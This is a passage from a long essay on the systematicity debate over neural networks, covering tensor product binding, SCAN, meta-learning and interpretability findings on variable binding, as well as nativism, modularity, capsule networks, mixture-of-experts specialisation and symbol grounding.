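Marcus's claim about networks was narrower than later summaries often suggest. He accepted that some networks can represent rules, and gave the example of a network with one input unit, one output unit and a connection of strength 1, which copies any number. The limit he described applied to networks that spread each variable over several units and learn by backpropagation or a similar method. For those networks the claim is right, because it follows from the training equations. A blog essay, *The Systematicity Challenge, Symbols, and Emergence in Connectionist Networks*, says Marcus argues that this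 style of training is fundamentally unable to learn variable binding. That is a much bolder claim, and experiments can refute it.

### Binding by multiplication

Fodor and Pylyshyn had complained that there were no serious proposals for giving a network's representations internal structure. The complaint went out of date within two years. Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), showed how to store a structured expression as a pattern of activity. In this scheme each item, or filler, is a list of numbers (a vector), and so is each role that an item can play. To bind a filler f to a role r, the network multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid called a tensor product and written f ⊗ r. It then represents the whole structure by adding the grids:

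S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + f₃ ⊗ r₃ + …

For "Mary loves John" the sum is

S = Mary ⊗ lover + loves ⊗ relation + John ⊗ beloved

*Biological Cognition*, a textbook chapter, represents a dog chasing a boy in the same way and gives the verb its own role. The example here omits the verb to keep the arithmetic short. Mary is (1, 0, 1), John is (1, 1, 0), the role of lover is (0.6, 0.8), and the role of beloved is (0.8, −0.6). Each binding of a person to a role is then a grid of three rows and two columns.

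| Row | Mary ⊗ lover | John ⊗ beloved | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, −0.6 | 1.4, 0.2 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 |

The network retrieves the lover by multiplying each row of the sum by the lover vector, entry by entry, and adding the products. The first row gives 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1, the second gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and the third gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. The result is (1, 0, 1), the vector for Mary. The same procedure with the beloved vector gives (1, 1, 0), the vector for John. "John loves Mary" produces a different grid from "Mary loves John", whereas adding only the vectors for Mary and John would give the same total for both sentences.

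The recovery is exact because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. In the lecture slides *Tensor Product “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Penn notes that recovery is also possible under the weaker condition that no role vector is a combination of the others. The scheme also uses few units. Marcus calculated that 23 units could bind any of 128 items to any of 4 variables, while a network with a separate unit for every pairing would need 512. But binding a whole sentence to a role, as in "Sue knows that Mary loves John", multiplies the size of the grid again.

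Fodor and Brian McLaughlin, another philosopher, objected in 1990 that the vector for Mary is not really present in the sum. Someone can calculate it from the grid, but no separate part of the grid stands for Mary, so on their view the vector cannot cause anything. Connectionists answered that a network can use the vector without first extracting it. Smolensky had shown that patterns of activity can carry structure, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had seemed to deny. But he had chosen that structure himself, and as Marcus noted, a tensor product stores a binding without doing anything with it. It was still unknown whether a network would learn to combine concepts from examples.

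### "Jump twice"

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) designed SCAN to test this. The network has to translate simple commands into sequences of actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "turn left twice" becomes LTURN LTURN. Thirteen words, including "around", "opposite", "thrice" and "after", make 20,910 commands, each with only one correct translation. Lake and Baroni divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways and trained 180 variants of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time.

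The best of the networks trained on a random 80% of the commands translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. Another network, trained on only 4% of the commands, still got about 93% of the others right.

In the length split, the networks trained on every command that takes up to 22 actions and were tested on commands that take 24 to 48. The highest-scoring network reached 20.8%. Some of the failure came from stopping too early, since the same network reached 60.2% when the researchers forced it to produce the right number of actions.

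The "jump" split came closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example. The networks were trained on "jump" only by itself, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. When tested on commands such as "jump twice", the best network got 1.2% right.

When Lake and Baroni held back "turn left" instead of "jump", the best network got 90.3% right. It had seen the action LTURN in many contexts, because LTURN also occurs in the translations of commands such as "walk left". The errors were still strange. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", which a person who had worked out the rule would be unlikely to get wrong.

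One could object that a network has no reason to assume that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. Lake and Baroni therefore added some combined "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 of them the network got 38.3% of the remaining commands right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network generalised, but gradually, and someone who understood "twice" should not have needed 32 demonstrations. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) questioned whether SCAN tests for strong generalisation. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Lake, Baroni and a colleague tried splits made only of rearranged familiar words. They found considerably more generalisation than before, but still judged that the networks had not learned the rules. According to the survey in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks, which have a different design, did better on SCAN but made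 equally unsystematic errors.

### Practice at combining

In 2017 Lake and Baroni suggested that training a network on many small tasks with similar rules might lead it to look for rules. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They also tested people, whom researchers in the earlier debate had mostly discussed without measuring.

Twenty-five people saw 14 instructions in an invented language, each paired with the coloured circles it stood for. "Dax" might mean a red circle, and "dax fep" three red circles. They then interpreted ten new instructions and gave the answer the rules required 80.7% of the time. When the correct answer was longer than any they had seen, they gave it 72.5% of the time. Many of their errors followed a pattern, such as giving exactly one circle for each word.

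The network was a small transformer, the type behind today's language models, with about 1.4 million adjustable connection strengths. Lake and Baroni gave it 100,000 practice tasks, each with its own randomly generated rules. In every task the network received a few examples and had to answer new questions, so it had to learn how to work out what a word like "fep" meant rather than memorise the meaning. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Some of the practice answers contained human-like mistakes, at about the human rate. The researchers froze the connections during the test, and the network gave the rule-based answer 82.4% of the time.

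They then used a simpler version of this training, which shuffled the meanings of words, on SCAN. An ordinary transformer provided the comparison.

| SCAN test | Best recurrent network (2017) | Ordinary transformer (2023) | Transformer with meta-learning (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 99.8% | 100% | 99.98% |
| "Jump" split | 1.2% | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| Length split | 20.8% | Not given | 0% |

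The two transformers had the same architecture, so the success on "jump" came from the training. The network failed completely on longer sequences, and it scored 0% on three types of new sentence structure in COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical form. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks but does not by itself extend to other kinds of task.

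Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argued that even the successes are weaker evidence than they seem. They found that, ignoring the arbitrary choice of words and colours, 179 of the 200 tasks used to check the network had combinations of operations that had already occurred in training. The network might therefore have memorised these combinations and learned only to attach the right labels. When they reran one of the trained networks ten times on every question, its success rates on the three worst tasks were 41%, 52% and 54%. On the worst, it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice", because the only example of the first also contained the second.

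The overlap with the training tasks is a serious problem for the claim that the network had learned to combine concepts in general. The poor scores are harder to interpret, because people missed about a fifth of the answers in Lake and Baroni's own experiment. A fair comparison would need human scores on the same difficult tasks. Woydt and colleagues concluded that neural networks have not yet learned to combine concepts systematically, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one very small network.

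### Size, variety and prompting

Language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to know whether a sentence structure is new to them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, therefore rely on artificial tests with controlled training data. They distinguish putting a known word into a familiar structure from building a structure that never occurred in training. They report that standard transformers do the first nearly perfectly on artificial benchmarks, although the ordinary transformer's score on "jump" shows that this depends on the benchmark. Transformers failed almost completely at the second in 2022. Researchers later traced part of that failure to accidental features of the test, such as a link between a structure and its position in the sentence. Removing these features without changing any meanings improved the transformers' performance significantly.

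More varied data helps, as the added "jump" commands had suggested. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, propose that ordinary training on text works as a kind of meta-learning, since each document has its own names and topics that a model must learn while processing it. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* supports the general idea with a small network that, after training on many tasks, could infer rules from a few examples and apply them to combinations of colour and animal missing from those examples.

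Prompting has closed the gap that meta-learning left on SCAN. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples showing how to split a long command into shorter ones and build up the answer. The model scored at least 99%, even on the length split, compared with 16% when the examples showed ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The researchers supplied the splitting method, and the model relied on symbols it wrote down as it worked. But a network without built-in rules did carry out a compositional procedure on commands longer than its examples.

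Some evidence points the other way. Lake and Baroni's preliminary tests in 2023 suggested that systematicity was still a challenge, or at least an open question, for GPT-4. The blog essay on systematicity describes a 2024 study in which changing the names in school arithmetic problems, or adding irrelevant sentences, sharply reduced the scores of the language models of the time. The essay adds that such failures tend to disappear within about a year. They are poor evidence for a permanent limit, but they suggest that those models were not always applying the general rule when they got the original problems right.

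### Symbols nobody put there

In Lake and Baroni's experiment with the invented language, a symbolic model that made human-like mistakes predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. Researchers have begun to examine and alter the internal workings of trained networks to find out whether the successful ones have learned something like variables.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on short programs that assign values to variables, such as a = 5, b = a, c = b, and asked for the value of one of them. The answer could be up to four steps away, among unrelated assignments. The network guessed at first, then used a crude shortcut that favoured assignments near the start, and later learned to follow the chain. The researchers altered its internal states during a run, checked how the answer changed, and found that it was using part of its internal workspace as a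 memory with addresses, from which certain components fetched a variable's value. Millière and Buckner describe this as learning systematic variable binding. Nobody had built in a binding operation, and the network learned one through the style of training that was supposed to make this impossible, so the bold version of Marcus's claim is wrong.

Full-sized language models also bind items. Millière and Buckner describe a 2023 study by Feng and Steinhardt, which found that when a text says Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, models add matching tags, which are themselves vectors, to their representations of each person and that person's country. When the researchers swapped the tags, the models' answers changed to match the new pairing. These models add vectors, whereas Smolensky's scheme multiplies the vectors for Mary and lover, but both methods keep track of which items belong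 together.

Yang, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the same ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus had played to infants, using arbitrary pieces of text instead of syllables. In a large Llama 3 model, they traced the answer through three groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text:

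1. Heads in the early layers turn each item into an abstract label according to its relation to the others, so that the first and third items of an ABA pattern share a label.
2. Heads in the middle layers work out from the earlier examples which label should come next.
3. Heads in the later layers find the item that carries this label and produce it as the answer.

The researchers copied the output of particular attention heads from a run on one pattern into a run on another, and the model's prediction shifted as each head's proposed function implied. Disabling the heads made the model perform worse. These results are stronger evidence than the correlations that Mondorf and colleagues found with ConceptARC puzzles. But the tasks are still very simple, and a model that uses labels for three-item patterns may use a cruder method for a paragraph about a family quarrel.

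### Does "mere implementation" count as being right?

A defender of the 1988 argument can count all of this as support. Fodor and Pylyshyn said from the start that a network might implement a symbol system, and they predicted that systematic thought would depend on structured representations. Researchers later examined networks that handle new combinations and found variables, bindings and operations that apply to any item. On this view, training rediscovered the symbolic architecture because no other architecture can produce systematic thought.

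A critic will object that no test result could now count against the argument, because its defenders can treat failure on a test of combination as confirmation that networks cannot be systematic, and success as proof that they implement symbols. The claim that networks "merely" implement symbols also needs defending. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that if networks only implemented symbols, they would matter as little to psychology as biochemistry does. But Wu and colleagues' network acquired its variables through training, and the symbolic description does not explain how. It also doesn't explain why the network in Lake and Baroni's experiment confused "twice" with "thrice".

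Both sides have a point because they mean different claims. The claim that designers must build in symbols or variables is wrong. Attention, which lets a transformer fetch information from anywhere in its input, does make binding easier, and Lake and Baroni agree that Fodor and Pylyshyn had not envisaged it. But this doesn't make the claim true, because the ordinary transformer also had attention and failed over 99% of the "jump" commands that the same architecture mastered after different training.

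The claim that any systematic thinker must contain structured representations, however it acquired them, is still undecided. The mechanisms found so far support it, but they come from a few simple tasks, and nobody has shown that a system without them could not do as well. The claim can be tested because Fodor and Pylyshyn said that a symbol system needs parts that are really present and that cause its behaviour. A network that reliably combined concepts without such parts would refute it.

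The claim that successful networks implement symbols is too vague to score if any successful network counts, whatever is inside it. To make it specific enough, its defenders would have to say before the next experiment whether a tag added to a vector is a symbol. The tag may well not be a symbol under Fodor and McLaughlin's strict view of what a part is, in which case the mechanism that Feng and Steinhardt found would count against the 1988 argument.

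## Building in specialised modules and innate knowledge

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about how a mind combines concepts and left open where the simplest concepts come from. Researchers who doubted that a uniform network could acquire these simple concepts usually proposed dividing the machine into specialised parts or giving it some knowledge before it started to learn. People often treat the two proposals as one because the best-known example of a mental module, the human capacity for language, is supposed to be both specialised and innate.

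A system can have specialised modules that all start out blank, and an undivided network can start with a good deal of knowledge. For example, a convolutional network, the standard design for recognising images in the 2010s, applies the same feature detectors at every position in the picture. This builds in the assumption that a cat in the corner is the same sort of thing as a cat in the middle, though the network has no built-in module for cats.

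### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a primitive concept

Fodor made his case for innate concepts in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and revised it for over thirty years. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, reconstruct three versions. The first runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept, as opposed to getting it from a bump on the head, a learner has to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them against examples.
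2. The learner has to state each hypothesis in concepts that he or she already has.
3. The new concept may be a combination of those, as when the made-up word "dax" turns out to mean "small or red". In that case the learner could express it all along, and the examples only show that this combination is the right one.
4. If the new concept is primitive, no combination of other concepts is equivalent to it, so the correct hypothesis would have to contain the very concept that the learner lacks.
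5. So nobody can learn a primitive concept, and learning never enables a mind to express something it could not express before.

This leaves open how many concepts are primitive. In 1981 Fodor added that attempts to define ordinary words had nearly all failed, which suggested that most concepts expressed by a single word are primitive. On this view, experience might trigger the concept of a carburettor but could not teach it. He admitted he was not convinced himself. By 2008 he was arguing that people cannot learn even "green or triangular", since anyone who can frame the hypothesis already has the concept. The psychologist Susan Carey (2014) calls the 1975 challenge "Mad Dog Nativism" and counts over 500,000 English words whose concepts would have to be innate.

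Many replies attack the first step, because people also learn by memorising, by association and by being told. Laurence and Margolis, in *Radical Concept Nativism*, complain that earlier critics had not explained how anyone acquires a new primitive concept. They sketch how a child could acquire a concept of a natural kind, such as dogs. The child notices an unfamiliar shape, sets up a new mental symbol for it, and assumes that things of this shape share some hidden nature. Dogs then come to trigger the symbol, even though the child has never stated what a dog is. Carey's example is number. Children first learn the counting words as a list without meanings, then match the first few to small sets of objects, and finally extend the pattern to the rest. The philosopher Georges Rey answered that such children must already have been able to express numbers, and had only made that ability usable.

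Rule and Piantadosi think the argument goes wrong at Rey's distinction. A mind that can follow the rules of a general-purpose computer can already express any computation, so learning cannot expand what it can express in principle. Learning can still change which concepts the mind can readily use. Similarly, no Python program can let Python compute something it could not compute before, yet people write useful new programs every day. Finding the right program takes information. For example, a learner needs about 20 bits to pick one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones, and acquiring that information can reasonably be called learning.

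The argument also applies to neural networks, as Rule and Piantadosi point out, since the architecture fixes in advance every setting that training could reach. But if that makes a concept innate, then a network with random connection strengths has an innate concept of a carburettor, and its designers have no reason to build anything in. In this form the claim is too vague to score as a prediction about machines. A more practical version is that a machine can learn only concepts it can define from a stock of concepts its designers supplied. That version is wrong, because language models have learned concepts without being given such a stock.

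Noam Chomsky argued that some knowledge of grammar is innate, and he long doubted that statistics about sentences could reveal their structure. Millière and Buckner cite language models that were trained only on text in which the subject and verb are adjacent, yet still made the verb agree with its subject when many words separated them. The claim that no learner could learn grammar from data, even in principle, now looks wrong. Chomsky's followers also make a narrower claim, that children hear too little language to settle on the right grammar without innate constraints. Language models do not refute this directly, because they train on far more words than any child hears.

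### Fodor's modules were not for thinking

Cognitive scientists use "module" for a part of the mind that is in some way distinct and specialised, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Modularity*. Fodor meant something much stricter in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine marks of a module, which include speed, a restricted subject matter, a fixed place in the brain and innateness. The most important is encapsulation: a module cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows. For example, someone who knows that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal still sees one as longer.

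Fodor thought that perception and language were modular in this sense and that the rest of thought was not. When people decide what to believe, anything they know may matter. Botany can bear on astronomy, if someone sees the connection, but an encapsulated system could not use such connections. *Moderately Massive Modularity* describes Fodor as holding that concepts operate in this central, unencapsulated part of the mind. He is therefore an odd authority to cite for the view that a machine needs modules to have concepts.

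He also drew a pessimistic forecast from this. He wrote that the more a process draws on everything a mind knows, the less anybody understands it, and that such processes are bad subjects for computational models, at least of the kind that cognitive scientists were used to. He was right about the models of 1983, but the claim does not hold for computational models in general. Language models routinely combine facts from distant subjects, although researchers still understand only fragments of how they do it.

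Unlike Fodor, evolutionary psychologists proposed that the whole mind is modular, like a Swiss Army knife. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who defended this view at length in 2006, had to drop encapsulation and most of the other features Fodor attributed to modules to make it plausible. One of his arguments, which is of interest to engineers, is that each part of a mind must be unable to reach most of what the mind knows, because the mind has to finish its computations in reasonable time. The standard reply is that a system can have access to everything it knows without searching all of it.

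### Two forecasts for machines

Marvin Minsky applied the idea to machines in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described a mind as a large collection of simple agents, none of them intelligent. To stack blocks, an agent called Builder sets off three others, Begin, Add and End. Add sets off Find, Get and Put, and so on down to agents that only grasp or let go. Minsky expected intelligence to come from the great variety of such agents, not from any single principle.

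The book doesn't say when such a society would begin to think or how large it would have to be, so its claim that one would be sufficient for thought is too vague to score. It does suggest that engineers would have to devise many different mechanisms. That was wrong, because today's language models repeat a few kinds of component in layer after layer, though training may still produce variety inside them.

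Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman made the best-known case for early knowledge in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They relied on research by Elizabeth Spelke and other psychologists into core knowledge, the understanding of objects, agents, number and space that infants show in their first months. A baby expects a solid object to keep existing behind a screen and not to pass through a wall. Lake and colleagues called intuitive physics and intuitive psychology "start-up software". They left open how much of it is innate, but thought it had to be in place early to make later learning fast. In one of their examples, a network had trained on about 924 hours of the video game *Frostbite*, while the human player it was compared with had practised for about two. They suggested that future networks might start with intuitive physics and psychology.

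The idea had wide influence. The ARC puzzles, on which ConceptARC is modelled, assume that the solver has core knowledge. Rodney Brooks's robots and Yann LeCun's proposed architecture divide the work among separate parts.

### Capsules

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wanted to build the relation between parts and wholes into them. Convolutional networks of the time usually contained pooling steps, which keep the strongest signal in each small region and discard its exact position. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) replaced these steps with capsules. A capsule is a group of units that together output a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that some object or part is present, and its direction describes properties such as position, size and tilt.

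Suppose that one capsule has detected a nose and another a mouth, and that a capsule in the next layer stands for a face. The network then goes through these steps:

1. It multiplies the output of each lower capsule *i* by a learned matrix, which gives a prediction û for each higher capsule *j*. The nose predicts where the face should be and how it should tilt.
2. It adds up the predictions for *j*, with weights c that start out equal: s = Σ c × û.
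3. It rescales the total to a length below 1, using v = (|s|² / (1 + |s|²)) × (s / |s|). A total of length 3 shrinks to 0.9, and one of length 0.1 to about 0.01.
4. It compares each prediction with v by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. A good match raises that prediction's weight, and the network repeats the process from step 2.

A nose and a mouth in their normal places predict the same face, so their predictions reinforce each other. If the mouth is above the nose, the predictions conflict and the face capsule's output vector stays short.

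Sabour and colleagues expected this routing to be far more effective than pooling. On handwritten digits, their network had an error rate of 0.25%, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with over four times as many parameters. On pairs of overlapping digits, the error rates were 5.2% and 8.1%. After training on undistorted digits, a capsule network classified 79% of slightly distorted ones correctly, compared with 66% for a convolutional network.

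These advantages are real, but they were shown on small images of digits. The repeated routing took a lot of computation, and *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018) gives this as the reason capsules had not been used on large collections of photographs such as ImageNet. Mathematicians still study the method, and *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) offers a proof that the routing converges, but no leading system uses it. Ordinary networks became much better at recognising objects from odd angles because they grew larger and were trained on more varied images, so the hope for capsules is rated "right outcome by another route".

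### Networks assembled for each question

Neural module networks build the structure of a question into the network that answers it. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015), Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues used a few types of module, each a small neural network, and connected them differently for each question about a picture, such as "Is there a red shape above a circle?"

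1. A standard grammar program analyses the sentence, and fixed rules turn the analysis into a plan of modules.
2. One "attend" module marks the red regions of the picture, and another marks the circles.
3. A "re-attend" module for "above" shifts the second set of marks upward.
4. A "combine" module keeps the regions that both sets of marks share.
5. A "measure" module checks whether anything is left and answers yes or no.

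The researchers trained all the modules together on questions, pictures and answers, without separately training the "above" module on what "above" means. Because many networks share the same modules, the system could answer questions whose layout had not appeared in training. On a new set of complex questions about shapes, it beat competing methods by as much as 25 percentage points.

The system's weak point was its first step, which reduced "What is flying?" and "What are flying?" to the same plan, although the right answers are "kite" and "kites". Andreas and colleagues therefore added an ordinary recurrent network that read the whole question. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey, attributed the method's limits to this first step. The follow-up, *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016), also trained the part that chooses the layout, and its system did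 well on questions about pictures and about American geography.

Leading models that take both images and text now answer compositional questions about pictures with one general network. Part of the modular approach remains when a language model writes a short program that calls separate vision tools, but the model plans the steps from its general training, without a fixed set of modules. The expectation that machines would answer these questions is another case of "right outcome by another route".

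### Parts that take turns

Goyal, Bengio and colleagues proposed a third design in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019). It was based on the observation that much of the world consists of processes that rarely affect one another, such as two balls that bounce around a box separately until they collide. The design has several small recurrent networks, each with its own memory. At every time step, each network compares the current input with a blank one, and only those that give the most weight to the real input update their memories. These active networks then fetch information from the others through attention. If one process in the world changes, most of the system should keep working as before.

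The researchers expected this design to help when conditions differed from training, and in small tests it did. In one test, the network had to remember a sequence through a gap and then repeat it. After training with gaps of 50 steps, it still succeeded with gaps of 200, while a standard recurrent network failed. It also predicted the paths of bouncing balls better. But transformers soon displaced recurrent networks in most large systems, and no leading model uses this design. Nobody has tried it at near the scale of a modern language model, so it is still undecided whether independent parts are the best way to cope with changed conditions.

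### What theory and controlled comparison add

All three designs assume that the world divides into parts and that a network should mirror that division. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could find the division by itself. They considered networks that receive only unlabelled data and are meant to learn one number for each underlying factor.

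Imagine pictures of a ball whose size *a* and brightness *b* vary independently, each following the same bell curve. A network might store *a* and *b*. It might equally well store these two mixtures:

u = (a + b) / √2 and v = (a − b) / √2

The mixtures are also independent of each other and follow the same bell curve, and anyone who knows u and v can recover a and b. The mixtures therefore fit any set of pictures as well as size and brightness do. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such alternatives exist whenever two or more independent factors generate the data. They also trained more than 12,000 networks and found that settings and random starting values often mattered more than the choice of method.

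The theorem proves that purely unsupervised learning needs some built-in assumption to separate the factors. This supports the nativists only slightly, because the assumption need not resemble knowledge of objects, and a designer can avoid the problem by supplying labels, captions or other extra information. The theorem also does not show that a machine needs a separate number for size to have the concept of size.

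*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) compared modular networks with uniform ones on data generated from known sets of rules, so the researchers knew which module should handle each example. The modular networks did clearly better when the researchers assigned each rule to its own module, especially when there were many rules. When the networks had to learn the assignment, much of the advantage disappeared, because some modules handled several rules and others did little.

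### What the experts in language models are expert in

One modular design has succeeded commercially. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts. For every token (a word or piece of a word), a router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores process it. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available Chinese model, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers but uses only eight per layer for any token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes this design as the dominant way to scale up language models. Companies adopted it mainly to save computation, and they don't assign each expert a speciality.

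Recent studies disagree about whether people can interpret the resulting specialities. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that the router computes its scores as weighted sums of a token's internal state. Tokens with similar states must therefore go to similar experts, and any specialisation comes from how the model arranges those states. They found many patterns that are hard to interpret. When different models answered the same mathematical question, their expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions.

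Herbst and colleagues automatically labelled hundreds of experts and found that they performed narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found that experts specialised in something closer to subject areas. They trained a second network to break a layer's output into about a million features, then calculated how much each expert contributed to each feature. In one layer of the Qwen model, 62.1% of the features had exactly one dominant expert, and different experts dominated largely different features. One expert handled mostly Java and Android programming, another front-end web code, and another geography and weather. GPT-5.5 wrote these labels, which may make a mixed collection of features sound more coherent than it is.

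Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. In six models, they identified the 6.25% of neurons (single units) that contributed most to text from a given domain, such as medicine or code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains. But the neurons for one domain were spread across experts that also served other domains. The router tended to choose experts with more of the relevant neurons, so a researcher can find that medical text goes to some experts more than others, even though none of them is devoted to medicine.

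On this evidence, experts correspond only loosely to human categories. Those categories are also mostly topics and routine tasks, not the concepts that the modular camp set out to explain. Programming, medicine and geography all require the concepts "inside" and "the same as", so there is little reason to expect a single expert to hold either.

### Modules that nobody designed

Jacob Andreas, who had built neural module networks by hand, later helped look for modules in networks that were not designed to have them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six language models on 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each area with a different network in the human brain.

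For every task, the researchers wrote pairs of problems that differed in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference in the answers and kept the top 0.1%. These sets of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% for two tasks in the same area and 3.0% for tasks in different areas. To check that the neurons mattered, they set the neurons for one task to their values from the alternative problem and measured how much accuracy fell on other tasks.

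| Area of the altered neurons | Average loss on other tasks in the same area | Average loss in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Tasks in one area also share vocabulary, which could produce such a pattern by itself. But GPT-2, an older model that represents word meanings but cannot do the reasoning, showed only the broad division between language and everything else. Han and colleagues suggest that separation keeps different computations, and what the model learns about each, from interfering with one another. Saving energy, a common explanation for specialisation in brains, cannot explain it here, because training does not penalise a model for using more neurons.

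*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) supports part of this finding. It found no causal interaction between the circuits for arithmetic and those for parsing sentences of similar complexity. Other results fit the finding less well. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, grouped the components of three older Llama models by the skills they supported, and the groups did not match psychologists' categories. Retraining the group for a skill worked no better than retraining a random group of the same size. They examined larger components and weaker models than Han and colleagues did, which may explain the difference. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) describes attention heads that serve several tasks and have different effects in different tasks, so neurons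 may be more specialised than attention heads.

These parts are not modules in Fodor's sense, because they lie in the same layers and nothing isolates them from one another. Even within an area, most of the important neurons differ from task to task. Still, these models show some division of labour, and Fodor had expected little of it in central thought.

The experiment is also relevant to start-up software, because the models averaged 81% on physical reasoning tasks, on topics such as buoyancy, stability and temperature, without a built-in physics module. For the abilities themselves, the 2017 forecast counts as "right outcome by another route". It is not yet clear whether a machine needs early knowledge to learn as quickly as a child does, since these models first needed training on a large part of the internet.

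Researchers also don't know whether a capable machine must have specialised parts. Han and colleagues showed that capable models have them, but the models they studied all learned in much the same way. A stronger test would be to train a network while penalising any separation between areas, and see whether it could still reason as well.

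## Learning concepts through senses and a body

The models that Han and colleagues tested had learned about buoyancy and stability from text, without ever handling objects. According to a long tradition in philosophy and robotics, such a system cannot really have these concepts, because concepts come from perceiving things and acting on them. This claim takes several forms, some much easier to test than others.

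### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one unknown word with other unknown words, so the learner keeps looking up words without finding out what any of them means. He thought this would be very difficult for someone who already spoke another language, and impossible for someone learning a first one. In his view, a purely symbolic program is like the first-language learner. Its symbols mean something to the people who use it, and the problem is how they could mean something to the program itself.

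His solution was to connect the simplest symbols to the senses:

1. The senses produce copies of the shapes that, say, horses cast on the retina. By comparing copies, the system can judge how alike two animals look.
2. The copies blend into one another, so they cannot show which animals are horses. A neural network therefore learns the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys.
3. The system attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features.
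4. Once it has "horse" and "stripes", it can learn "zebra" from a description, without seeing one.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes this as a collaboration in which networks link names to objects and a symbolic system combines the names into descriptions. Concepts remote from the senses would be built from chains of these descriptions.

Harnad also suggested that the lack of grounding might explain why symbolic AI had achieved so little. This suggests a prediction that a machine given only symbols will not learn to describe the world, or respond to descriptions of it, as people do. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was attacking only symbolic AI, whereas Searle's Chinese room was also aimed at networks. A language model is hard to place in Harnad's argument because it is a network but has learned from text, which is very like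 the dictionary he described.

Some roboticists thought the problem was already solved or badly posed. Luc Steels, whose robots invented shared words for things they saw, declared it solved in the title of a 2008 paper. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls the problem ill-posed because it starts with symbols that a designer has supplied, which must then be attached to the world.

### Robots without a model of the world

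Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to do without symbols. In the 1980s he built robots from layers of simple behaviours. In one robot, the lowest layer moved it away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors fairly directly, and the higher layers could override the lower ones. Brooks gave the robot no central map because he held that sensing the world directly works better than consulting a stored model of it.

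Brooks expected that engineers could reach human-level intelligence by starting with insect-like robots and adding layers. He also argued in 1990 that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. His method worked well for simple navigation, and the company he co-founded went on to sell millions of robot vacuum cleaners, but these results fell far short of human-level intelligence.

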